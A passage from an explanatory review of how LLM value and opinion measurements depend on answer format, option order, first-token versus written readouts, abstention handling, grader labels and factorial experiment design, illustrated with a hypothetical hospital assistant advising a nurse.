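Röttger and colleagues report that the open answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions than the forced ones. The models may simply have been more inclined to agree when they had to choose an option. Many of the test's social statements have an authoritarian slant, for example that accepting discipline is the most important thing for children to learn. A model that agrees with most statements will look authoritarian on these, and will look more libertarian if it starts disagreeing, even if it has no view about discipline.

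The order of the options may have contributed, since the prompt listed disagreement first and agreement last. The open prompts also changed more than the format, because a model asked to imagine itself as a podcast guest may play a character with opinions, and podcast guests often appear in order to disagree with something. Pairing each statement with its opposite and reversing the options would help separate these explanations.

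### How averaging over both orders can remove a preference

Option order and labels can produce what looks like an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a survey by the US Census Bureau. They shuffled the answers among the letters and measured how much more often than chance a model chose "A":

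$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

where $P(\text{A})$ is the probability of choosing the letter A, averaged over the different orders, and $k$ is the number of options. Every model had a substantial A-bias. For GPT-2, simply reversing the answers to the question about a person's sex could make the model seem to represent a population with far too many women.

Suppose a researcher asks the hospital's assistant to choose between "Report" and "Talk" as advice for the nurse. The assistant's preference adds some points to the logit of "Report", and the letter A adds some points to whichever option comes first. The softmax formula at a temperature of 1 then gives these chances of choosing "Report":

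| Preference for "Report" | Pull of the letter A | "Report" is A | "Report" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| 1 | 5 | 99.8% | 2% | 51% |

In the first row, a researcher who used only one order would conclude that the assistant strongly favours reporting. Averaging over both orders removes this apparent preference, which came entirely from the option's letter.

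The last row shows a less obvious problem. The assistant does prefer reporting, but the letter affects its answers so strongly that the average is still close to 50%. Averaging the logit leads instead of the percentages would recover the preference, but this requires access to token probabilities.

The other main result from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues was that, after they averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform, as if the models had picked at random. But small models had an especially strong A-bias, so the averaging could have hidden preferences in some of them. The questions also asked about matters such as health insurance and recent births, on which a language model has no obvious reason to favor any answer, so moral questions might give a different result.

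### Reversed scales and cover letters

Newer and larger models are also sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. Both changes altered the answers of all five models.

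To judge the size of the changes, Khan and colleagues rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the changes with differences between 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-point scale, and the format changes often had a larger effect. Format can therefore matter more than nationality, but this does not show that it matters more than the differences between individuals, because people within a country usually disagree much more than countries differ from one another.

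The researchers also looked for preferences that the models had not stated directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs into pairs with opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. There were 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions defined by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The models either compared the two letters in a pair on a five-point preference scale or rated each letter separately. The two methods gave significantly different results for three of the six dimensions, and the direct comparisons tended to produce more extreme preferences.

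A model with stable judgements could produce some of this difference. If it judges two letters to be worth 3.8 and 4.2 on a scale that allows only whole numbers, it gives both a 4 when rating them separately, but slightly prefers the second when comparing them directly. Rounding can't explain why answers change when the same scale is reversed.

Adding a neutral option made the largest difference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues reproduced unequal preferences among 11 countries using a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

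They conclude that GPT-4o values the lives equally when equality is an available answer. That may be too generous, because a model could learn in training that neutrality is the acceptable answer and still favor one country when it has to choose. The forced scale could reveal that preference or create one from something as trivial as the order in which the countries are listed. Either way, the results don't support Mazeika and colleagues' description of the ranking as a deeply ingrained bias.

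### Whether human questionnaires work on models

Questionnaires can also produce a consistent profile that doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared the two in eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The models rated questionnaire items about Schwartz's values and personality. To assess conversation, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to 104 real questions. An earlier study of 681 people had shown which values and traits went with which replies.

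A long and a short version of the values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the long questionnaire and the model's replies was only 0.31. For personality traits, the two correlations were 0.77 and 0.26.

Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognised what the questionnaire items measured. An item about having a forgiving nature plainly measures agreeableness, and a model trained to be pleasant can easily give the approved response. When asked whether a text measured a given value or trait, the models had average F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaire items, but only 0.09 for conversational replies.

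The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, replacing "is talkative", for example, with a description of someone who keeps conversations going. The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in personality scores before the rewording and 24% after it. For values, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. Recognisable wording therefore explains a good part of the consistency in personality scores, but perhaps not much of the consistency in value scores.

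Demographic personas showed a similar gap. When a system prompt gave the model an age, gender, education level or political orientation, its answers to the long values questionnaire shifted in roughly the same direction as those of real people in that group. The average cosine was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the conversational replies.

The conversation measure also has weaknesses. The probability of a fixed reply depends on its length and wording as well as its values. The score also does not compare each reply with alternatives to the same question, so a value could rank highly because the replies to its questions happen to be predictable. Correcting for length did not remove the gap, and people's ratings of the same replies reflected the expected values, so the replies are not just noise. But people rated how close each reply came to their own thinking, which is a different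 task from predicting its words. Letting the models write their own replies would be a better test if researchers could reliably label the values in them.

A tendency to agree with everything is probably another reason the questionnaires fail. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree more with items such as "is talkative" usually agree less with reversed items such as "is quiet", with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with one kind of item also agreed more with its opposite. This fits the one-way switches in the Political Compass Test.

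### Does forced choice inflate or deflate values?

Didenko and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether forced choice makes a model's leaning look stronger or weaker than it is in free text. GPT-4o's ranking of countries suggests that forced choice makes it look stronger. So does a spot check of an earlier test of cultural values, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

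Didenko and colleagues cite the nearly uniform answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found as evidence of deflation. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues as evidence of inflation, because cultural effects became stronger when the models no longer had to choose from a list. But that result seems to support deflation, since it means the list was weakening the effects. Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent.

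Forced choice can make the same model's values look stronger than they are in some cases and weaker in others, so it may not inflate or deflate values in general. Greedy decoding can make a slight lead for "Report" look like certainty, while a strong bias toward the letter A can hide a real preference when a researcher averages over both answer orders.

GYROval itself is a forced-choice test of 224 scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. It measures whether models favour obedience or emancipation, and sacred or secular values. The scenarios combine seven topics, eight aspects of these values and four roles for the model, such as giving advice, acting for the user or judging someone else's behaviour. Twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the test, and eleven also took it in Russian and at a second temperature.

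The scores depended heavily on the role. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else and 57.3% when acting for the user. The models' ranking was more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, although some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The rankings agreed more than expected by chance when the role, topic, language or temperature changed.

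The option order was fixed, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify it automatically. A model that preferred second options would therefore score highly in every role, topic and language, and its rank would be stable even if it had no stable values. A pilot reportedly found no substantial order effects, but its records lack the sample size and the models used. The test also had no open answers, so it can't show whether forced choice raised or lowered the scores.

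### No stable value, or a stable response to format

These experiments can be read as evidence that there is no stable value to measure. The best support for this reading comes from rewordings and reversed scales. Asking a model for its "view" instead of its "thoughts" gives it no new reason to accept or reject sex outside marriage, so if its answer changes, the answer presumably didn't come from a settled position on the subject. The weak link between questionnaire answers and conversational replies also supports this reading.

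Alternatively, a model may have a stable disposition that it expresses differently depending on context, including answer format, much as a person may speak frankly to friends and cautiously to a pollster. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, all 42 switches between forced and open answers went in the same direction, whereas random instability should have produced at least a few in the other. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave no contradictory answers on 39 of the 62 statements, and Mistral gave none on 48. GPT-4's reluctance to pick an option under any instruction is also a stable disposition, even though the test treats it as missing data.

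But a stable disposition need not be political. A habit of agreeing with statements, or of choosing the last option, would also produce consistent switches between formats. A leaning should count as a political value only if it persists when the statement is reversed. A model that agrees that the rich are too highly taxed should disagree that they pay too little, in both option orders and in its own words. If it does so only in some formats, a researcher could use half of the statements to estimate the effect of format, then try to predict the answers to the other half. Successful predictions would favour the second reading.

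Röttger and colleagues think both readings may be partly right. On some statements their models gave the same opinion however the researchers asked, while on others each prompt seemed to draw from a range of possible opinions. A single point on the compass doesn't show this difference, so reporting how often each statement gets the same answer across formats is more informative.

They also recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting tested, and choosing a setting close to real use. A hospital that wants to know how its assistant will advise nurses should collect full replies to questions nurses might ask, in several wordings. The assistant's level of agreement with "Rules matter more than loyalty" could be a poor substitute for those replies.

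## One moral choice read from probabilities, a chosen option and a full answer

Researchers can get different measurements of a model's values from the nurse's question, depending on whether they score the model's token probabilities, chosen option or full reply.

On dilemmas with two courses of action, the probabilities, the chosen option and the full answer agree fairly well in recent models, provided the researcher cancels out the effects of option labels and order. They are most likely to disagree when a model tends not to choose, because each readout treats an abstention differently.

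### Two probabilities and no text

In the moral-ranking study described earlier, Wasson and colleagues used probabilities to measure the choices of five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They labelled the two situations 1 and 2 in the prompt and told the model to respond with only a number. They then rescaled the first-token probabilities of "1" and "2" to add up to one.

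The tests described earlier ask whether one fixed ranking fits a set of choices, which is possible only if the choices are transitive, meaning that they contain no cycles. Wasson and colleagues also ran a test that lets the model draw a different ranking each time it chooses. For three principles, this requires among other things that

$$P(\text{harm} > \text{disloyalty}) + P(\text{disloyalty} > \text{desecration}) - P(\text{harm} > \text{desecration}) \le 1$$

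where each $P$ is the probability of calling the first act worse than the second. If the first two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, at least 70% of the draws must put harm above disloyalty and disloyalty above desecration. All of those draws also put harm above desecration, so the third probability can't be below 0.7.

The study used seven principles, which have 5,040 possible rankings. The researchers tested whether any weighted mixture of these rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities in a set, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. None of Gemini's 12 sets passed, but their average did. Averaging can create this kind of consistency but cannot remove it, because an average of weighted mixtures is also a weighted mixture.

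A model that fails such a test may still have a ranking. Suppose a model ranks harm one point above disloyalty and disloyalty one point above desecration, measured in logits, and the label "1" adds three points to whichever situation comes first. If the prompts show harm before disloyalty, disloyalty before desecration, and desecration before harm, the model picks the first situation every time and produces a cycle. If they show desecration before disloyalty and both before harm, the model still picks the first situation every time, but its choices form a consistent ranking that reverses its real one. Something like this may have happened with Grok. In one of its sets, reversing the presentation order moved physical harm from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad.

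Differences in severity could also distort the rankings. Human raters had judged the physical-harm violations more severe than the disloyal ones at every severity level in the study. A model that ranks harm first and disloyalty last may therefore be responding to severity, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge.

This readout needs no random draws or grader, and it shows how close a choice was. It ignores all tokens except the two labels, but those labels received at least 98.4% of the probability on average in every model tested. The readout also leaves out any reasoning the model might have done first. It only works when the provider reveals token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to exclude Anthropic's Claude models.

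### When the written answer differs from the first token

The most probable option letter at the first token often differs from the option the model goes on to choose. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, using greedy decoding. They then compared the most probable option letter with the label given to the full reply by a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies.

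The two readouts disagreed on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and on 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explain much of the smallest model's higher rate, since it refused to answer about half the questions.

The option probabilities and the full answer can disagree even under greedy decoding, because the probability readout ranks only the option letters. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.9, "C" with 0.02 and "A" with 0.01. The researcher records C because it outranks A, but the reply begins with "I" and may end in a refusal or a choice of A.

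Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch. Showing the model an example of the format increased it in five of the six models, apparently because the example ended with "Answer: C". With the example, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, but its written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who read only the first token would therefore usually have attributed the third-listed opinion to the model.

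Written answers also varied less when the options were reordered, in five of the six models. Some of this consistency may come from refusals, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its written answers.

Some newer models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways the first token can mislead. The most probable token may not be an option letter, or it may look like one but be an ordinary word, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". They address this by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This raised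 the measured accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the knowledge test MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1%.

We can tell that the lower score on a knowledge test was misleading because the test has an answer key. An opinion survey has no key, so the same error would look like an opinion. Prefilling, the remedy, began as a way to get past refusals, so it will probably remove abstentions along with irrelevant first words. Losing abstentions matters more when measuring values than when measuring knowledge. Prefilling also doesn't always help. On a test built from short moral stories, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 83.4% to 93.2% but lowered that of an older Gemma model from 77.5% to 64.3%.

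The size of the mismatch still depends on the model. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), models rated general statements about kinds of things. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of the statements, while an OLMo model did so for as few as 58%. One reason for the mismatch is that models write numbers token by token. Suppose the rating 50 has a probability of 0.3, while 70 and 75 have 0.2 each. If each digit is its own token, greedy decoding starts with "7", although 50 is the most probable rating.

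Wasson and colleagues' results are probably less exposed to these problems, because their two labels took nearly all the probability.

### How an abstention becomes a preference

Suppose the hospital's assistant can answer "A" (report the colleague), "B" (talk to her first) or "Neither", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. A restricted format rules out "Neither", and the software rescales what is left:

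$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{A or B}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.1} = 0.75$$

An assistant that mostly declines to choose now appears to favour reporting by three to one. Other scoring rules give other results from the same probabilities:

| Rule | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report all three | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Ban "Neither" and rescale | 75% | 25% | – |
| Divide "Neither" equally between A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
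| Ban "Neither" and decode greedily | 100% | 0% | – |

When a written reply contains no valid option, *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides it equally among the options. This never changes which option ranks first, but it makes a model that often abstains look undecided.

The 75% correctly describes what the assistant would do if it had to pick, which matters if the hospital's software accepts only A or B. But it is a poor description of the advice nurses would get when the assistant can answer freely.

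Taking a ratio of probabilities hides abstentions just as well. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) measures moral judgement with eight answer words, four for approval (such as "acceptable" and "yes") and four for disapproval (such as "unacceptable" and "no"). The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{approve}}}{P_{\text{disapprove}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{approve}}$ is the total probability of the four approving words and $P_{\text{disapprove}}$ that of the four disapproving ones. The measure avoids option letters, and the logarithm keeps small shifts visible when one side is already very unlikely. But totals of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same score, about 1.1, as totals of 0.003 and 0.001, where more than 99% of the probability is on other words. Publishing the combined probability of the eight words next to each score would distinguish such cases.

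Scoring whole options introduces a different distortion. Shen and colleagues compare three readouts: the probability of the option's letter, a score for the complete option (such as "A. Strongly agree"), and the share of written replies that choose it. The score for the complete option is the inverse of its perplexity, which equals the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t\right)^{1/n}$$

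where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$ given the ones before it. Once the model has written "A", the words that follow are nearly certain because the prompt has already listed them. If the letters have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and three almost certain tokens follow each, the scores are 0.93 and 0.71. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 57% and 43%. A clear preference now looks like a slight one, although nothing about the model has changed.

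The results from all three readouts changed noticeably when Shen and colleagues varied the prompt or the option labels. Across scenarios, the measured values also correlated only weakly with the models' ratings of related actions. For a question on the importance of family, for example, the models rated actions such as taking in elderly in-laws or finding them a care home.

### Eight ways to produce a survey answer

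Some researchers use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. Because the real answers are known, they can compare readouts directly. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four surveys of political attitudes from the United States and Germany. Ten open models generated 32 million predicted answers in total from descriptions of real respondents.

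Restricted choice, in which the model fills in a short data format that accepts only the listed options, predicted individuals best overall. On the three surveys about voting, its F1 score was 0.15 to 0.24 higher than that of first-token probabilities. On the fourth survey, about social change, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

The restriction itself doesn't seem to cause the improvement. Limiting the first token to valid options raised the score by only 0.05 to 0.08 on the voting surveys and lowered it on the fourth survey. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that structured formats help because they resemble tasks from the models' training, in which case the format would matter more than the ban on other answers.

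Restricted choice was also fairly stable when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. In the largest models, agreement between versions was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. First-token probabilities scored 0.27. Letting the model answer freely and then sort its own answer scored 0.76 but took much more computation. In three of the four surveys, the best way to predict the spread of answers within a group was to have the model write out a percentage for every option.

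These results give good reason to use restricted choice for predicting survey respondents. They are little help in deciding how to measure a model's own values, and Ahnert and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The researchers had left out respondents who gave no answer, so every correct prediction was one of the listed options. Someone testing the hospital's assistant can't assume that its usual response is among the listed options, because it may usually decline to take sides.

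### Ratings, yes-or-no verdicts and free text

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared different ways of measuring the same moral choices in newer models. Huang gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 dilemmas, each with a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and keeping to the rule. The models rated each option separately on a numerical scale, gave verdicts such as yes or no, and in another test stated a decision in their own words.

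To separate a model's stance from its attraction to a word, Huang asks whether it approves of a course and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let $p_+$ be the probability of an answer in favour of the course when "yes" expresses it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the stance and $b$ the pull of the word, both from −1 to 1. Suppose the hospital's assistant answers "yes" 90% of the time to "Do you approve of reporting her?" and 70% of the time to "Do you oppose reporting her?" Then $p_+$ is 0.9 and $p_-$ is 0.3, so the stance is only 0.2 while the pull towards "yes" is 0.6. A researcher who asked just one of the questions would find either strong support for reporting or strong opposition to it.

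Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest such pull, −0.91, when it answered without reasoning. Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", and attributed −0.70 of the pull to the word "no" and −0.21 to whichever option came last. With reasoning, the total pull was 0.70 closer to zero.

GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no pull in this test (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whatever its label or position, so it tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. The two results are compatible only if the yes-or-no format cancels this tendency, perhaps through a pull towards the word "no". A researcher who relied on the yes-or-no test alone would have rated Luna among the most consistent models.

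Free-text replies avoid these labels. Huang showed the model the dilemma and both courses of action, and asked for a decision. Judge models from two families then recorded which course the model chose in each reply. Both families found a decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies both had scored, and never recorded opposite decisions.

The stances from free text also matched the numerical ratings well (median correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas), and the balanced yes-or-no answers equally well. This is fairly strong evidence that the models have consistent leanings on these dilemmas, and it counts against the view that every measured value comes from the format. The consistency may not extend to less familiar questions, because the dilemmas were already published and could have been in the training data. A high correlation also shows only that two readouts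 order the dilemmas similarly, so one of them could still make every preference look stronger.

### Slant without a stated decision

Huang's prompt asked for a decision, but ordinary replies often don't contain one. Suppose two versions of the hospital's assistant both end their advice with "Only you can decide." One devotes four sentences to the danger to patients, presents the duty to report as settled, and adds that "some people might feel" loyalty to a colleague. The other opens with the sister's lack of insurance, explains how to start a private conversation, and mentions the ward manager in its last clause. Huang's judges would presumably record no clear commitment for either, even though a nurse would get different advice from each.

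The slant here lies in what each reply includes and omits, where it hedges and how much space it gives each side. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue for open answers in simulations of public opinion because fixed options hide unexpected topics, minority views and reasoning. Of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed, 11 included any open text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

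*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measures stance in a more natural setting, using politicians' social media posts. The model answers five direct questions about each post, such as whether it agrees, and also writes a reply and a comment. Because the post stays the same, a difference between the direct answers and the written ones must come from how the researchers asked for and scored the responses.

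Open answers have to be turned into data, often by another language model, whose scoring rule can create a preference just as a restricted format can. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (1). Most of the models tested scored left of centre.

Suppose 100 answers include 10 that lean left, 10 that lean right and 80 that are balanced. A grader with only two labels has to call each balanced answer left-leaning or right-leaning. If it calls 60 of them left-leaning and 20 right-leaning, the average score is −0.4 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and the model looks clearly left-wing only because of how the grader labeled the balanced answers. Adding a third label for balanced answers would remove most of the problem, and so would publishing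 how the grader scores replies that people consider neutral.

Two models with similar training could share a slant and agree on the wrong label, so agreement between model graders is limited evidence that a label is right. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which scores models' answers in political role-play over several turns, treats such agreement as a sign of how clearly an answer shows political values. Huang's high agreement doesn't rule out this problem, because finding a stated decision is much easier than judging whether a reply gives one side too little space.

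Paired requests make grading somewhat easier. A researcher could ask the hospital's assistant for the best case for reporting and the best case for staying silent, then compare refusals, length, caveats and the strength of the arguments. Refusals and length take little judgement to grade. She would want graders from different model families to score the strength of the arguments, and a sample of answers scored by people who don't know which model wrote them. Even a fair comparison would miss a slant that appears only when the nurse asks an open question, so the test should include open questions too.

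### Matching the readout to the question

Which readout is best depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable readout | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How close the choice between two options was | First-token probabilities in both orders | Probability on all other tokens |
| What the assistant does when software accepts only listed options | Restricted choice in the format the software uses | How often it abstains without the restriction |
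| How a described person would answer a survey | Restricted choice, or percentages that the model writes out for a group | Match with real respondents |
| Which decision the assistant recommends | Full reply, with another model recording the decision | Share of replies without a decision |
| Whether its advice leans to one side without stating a decision | Full replies to paired and open requests | Agreement between model graders and people |

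## Assigning a change in behaviour to one stage when several vary

Suppose the hospital adds the line about patient safety to its assistant's system prompt and, in the same release, replaces two answer buttons with free text. The assistant is now less likely to recommend reporting the colleague, although the new line should have made it more likely to. Comparing the assistant before and after the release can't show what each change did, so the hospital has to test each change alone and both together.

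An experiment that changes two stages can measure the effect of each change under stated conditions, but it can't always divide the total effect between them, because part of it may arise only when both changes are present. Recent studies that vary several stages at once disagree widely about how much wording, order and chance matter, partly because they include different questions and alternatives.

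### Four conditions and two ways to count

A factorial design tests every combination of settings. These invented figures give the share of answers that favour option A, which is to report the colleague:

| | Forced choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Value prompt | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The prompt raises the share by 0.20 under forced choice and by 0.10 with open answers, so its average effect is +0.15. Open answers lower the share by 0.30 without the prompt and by 0.40 with it, an average of −0.35. The interaction is the difference between the prompt's two effects:

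$$(0.50 - 0.40) - (0.90 - 0.70) = -0.10$$

The whole release moves the share from 0.70 to 0.50, a change of −0.20. How that splits depends on which change one counts first:

| Counted first | Prompt | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Format | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Average of both orders | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They add up to the right total because the rule gives each change half of the interaction, but nothing in the model corresponds to that halving. Another analyst could report +0.20 for the prompt, −0.30 for the format and −0.10 for their interaction, and this would fit the four measured shares just as well.

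The hospital rarely needs the split. If it has decided to keep open answers and is deciding whether to delete the line, the relevant figure is +0.10.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. If the prompt had raised the share with open answers from 0.40 to 0.72, the interaction would be +0.12 in shares but zero in log-odds, because the prompt would add 1.35 to the log-odds in both formats. With the original figures, the prompt adds 1.35 under forced choice and only 0.41 with open answers, so the interaction appears on both scales.

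The number of conditions in a full design grows quickly. With two settings for each of the six stages from prompt to readout, there are 64 conditions, and the six changes can be counted in 720 orders. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of the Political Compass Test, varies language, wording, the order of the answer labels and other features, which gives 134,400 combinations. It tests a sample chosen to cover each factor's settings evenly. Such a sample is enough to estimate each factor's average effect, but it can easily miss an effect that occurs only when a particular language and label order are combined.

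### How many answers an interaction needs

With $n$ answers in a condition, the standard error of a share $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 200 answers and a share near 0.5, the standard error of the share is about 0.035. The interaction combines the errors of all four conditions, so its standard error is about 0.063, and the 95% interval around −0.10 runs from roughly −0.22 to +0.02. Because this interval includes zero, the hospital could not rule out that the prompt works equally well in both formats. The two average effects have half the interaction's standard error, and both are clearly different from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of −0.10, the hospital would need about 620 answers per condition.

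If all of those answers are to a single question, they provide little evidence about other questions. Huang made 1.35 million calls in the yes-or-no study, but each comparison used at most 18 dilemmas, so Huang calculated the uncertainty by resampling dilemmas rather than calls.

A setting may also fail to do what it was supposed to do, so its effect is worth checking. When Huang requested low reasoning effort from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. The "no reasoning" and "low reasoning" conditions would therefore have been nearly identical, and a researcher comparing them might have concluded that reasoning makes no difference.

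### Dividing the variance

Score an answer $Y$ as 1 if it favours option A and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the condition. The total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid c]\big)$$

The first part is the average variance from sampling within a condition, and the second is the variance of the conditions' averages. In the invented experiment they are 0.198 and 0.037, so sampling accounts for 84% of the total variance. The format accounts for 13%, the prompt for 2.4% and their interaction for 0.3%.

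A format change that moves the share by 35 points thus explains only 13% of the variance between single answers. Averaging over 200 answers removes nearly all the sampling variation, and the format then explains about 81% of the variance between averages. A percentage of variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes single answers or averages.

When each prompt is repeated only a few times, sampling noise also looks like an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) show this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by labelling identical inputs as different prompts. With two calls per condition, the usual estimate of the wording effect was 0.041, although the true effect was zero. The usual formula counts each call as agreeing with itself, which makes verdicts within a condition look too consistent. Using only pairs of different calls brought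 the estimate to −0.005.

### Lower temperature, greater dependence on wording

Feng and colleagues come closest to varying every source of instability together. They studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, and crossed 48 rewordings of the instructions with both orders of the answers, four repeated calls and three temperatures. Their measure is the chance that two verdicts on the same item disagree, which they divide by source. For Qwen3.6-27B, the main components were:

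| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

At temperature 0, repeated calls almost always agreed, but the verdict depended more on wording and order. To see why, suppose "Report" leads by one logit under one wording and "Talk" leads by one logit under another. At temperature 1, the assistant recommends reporting 73% of the time under the first wording and 27% under the second. At temperature 0, these rates become 100% and 0%, so the answer depends entirely on the wording.

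Without the correction for repeated calls, the wording estimate for Qwen was 0.055 at both temperatures, so the usual method would not have shown the increase. Gemma4-31B changed in the same direction but much less. These judges assessed answer quality, not moral questions, but the arithmetic applies to any choice between two options.

### Why studies report different shares

In some evaluations, the readout contributes more than the prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses, varying the wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature, and repeating the calls. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the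 wording added 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, and the effect of temperature was negligible. Repeated calls contributed little only because the score had already averaged over them.

Messing's other results show that the share of variance attributed to wording depends heavily on what counts as a rewording. On the knowledge test MMLU, four wordings together explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving an answer. Including this wording and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Messing excluded it because it also changed the answer format, which seems right, but a less careful study could have reported that wording explains most of the variance.

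The share of variance attributed to each stage can also change when the same outputs are scored on a different measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling from the same model. For fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas, the prompt explains 4% and repeated sampling 34%.

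For values, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared noise with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions from an international values survey and calculated

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where the three terms are the standard deviations across random seeds, across 30 system prompts with different tones and personas, and across the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. In those cases, a single answer is a poor guide to how the model differs from the others.

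The figure of 49 is approximate. Adding two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if they are independent, since 0.6 and 0.6 combine to about 0.85 rather than 1.2. But the seed variation measured for the commercial models is a lower bound, because their providers allowed little or no control over sampling. Nguyen and Ahmad also tested the effect of wording on the open models at temperature 0 and the effect of seeds at temperature 1. If those models behave like Qwen in Feng and colleagues' tests, wording would have had a smaller effect at temperature 1.

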